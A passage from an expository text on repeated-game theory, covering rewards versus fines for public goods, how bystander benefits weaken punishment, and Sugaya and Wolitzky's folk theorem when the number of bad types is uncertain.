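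The main example is a public good. In each round people either work, which lowers their own payoff but benefits everyone else, or shirk. They can also send each other money, but one cent of every dollar sent is lost. Rewarding workers does not prevent shirking in a large population. Someone who always shirks and never pays still enjoys the public good, while payments among the others do not raise the others' average payoff. The shirker therefore does better than average, so optimising players would rather do the same.

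Fines can work where rewards fail, because they can push a shirker's payoff below the average. Payments from a single rich sponsor can also work if everyone knows the sponsor is optimising, because the workers no longer have to fund one another. But if there are many sponsors and each has some independent chance of never paying, almost all sponsors in a large population stop paying and almost everyone shirks.

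The benefits that cooperation brings to bystanders can also weaken punishment. Suppose that helping a partner costs the helper C, gives the partner B, and gives everybody else X. If a defector is shunned while the others go on helping each other, the defector misses a net benefit of B − C per round. But the defector receives X from every act of help among the others, whereas a cooperating player does not receive X from their own help or their partner's. This gives the defector an advantage of 2X. Shunning therefore leaves defectors worse off than the average only if

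X < (B − C)/2.

With B = 3 and C = 1, patient optimising players can sustain cooperation when X is below 1 and everyone sees all past actions. When X is above 1, almost everyone in a large population defects, even though cooperation is then more valuable to society.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for games where punishment can hold defectors far enough below the average. Optimising players begin by taking an action that bad types never take, which reveals their type to everyone. From then on they play as if all the types were known. A player does not benefit from delaying this action, because the others treat anyone who has not taken it as a bad type.

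### Knowing how many players are bad

The theorem depends on uncertainty about the number of bad types. If everyone knows that exactly 1,000 of 10,000 players are bad, an optimising player who pretends to be bad raises the apparent total to 1,001. Others can then detect the pretence without knowing which players are the real bad types. Here Δ is 1, so the bound is uninformative.

Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but have not proved, that in a population of fixed size, sufficiently patient players could then cooperate in nearly every round, as long as this gives them more than universal defection. If they are right, optimising players in the example would average 0.6 and bad players 0.933, and welfare would reach the conditional benchmark of 0.633. Welfare would be slightly higher than in separate relationships between identifiable players, because optimising players would keep cooperating even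 with partners who turned out to be bad.

The count would have to be very accurate. If players knew only that the number of bad types was one of ten equally likely consecutive values around 1,000, Δ would be about 0.1. The direct calculation would then give an upper bound of 0.393 on welfare at any equilibrium.
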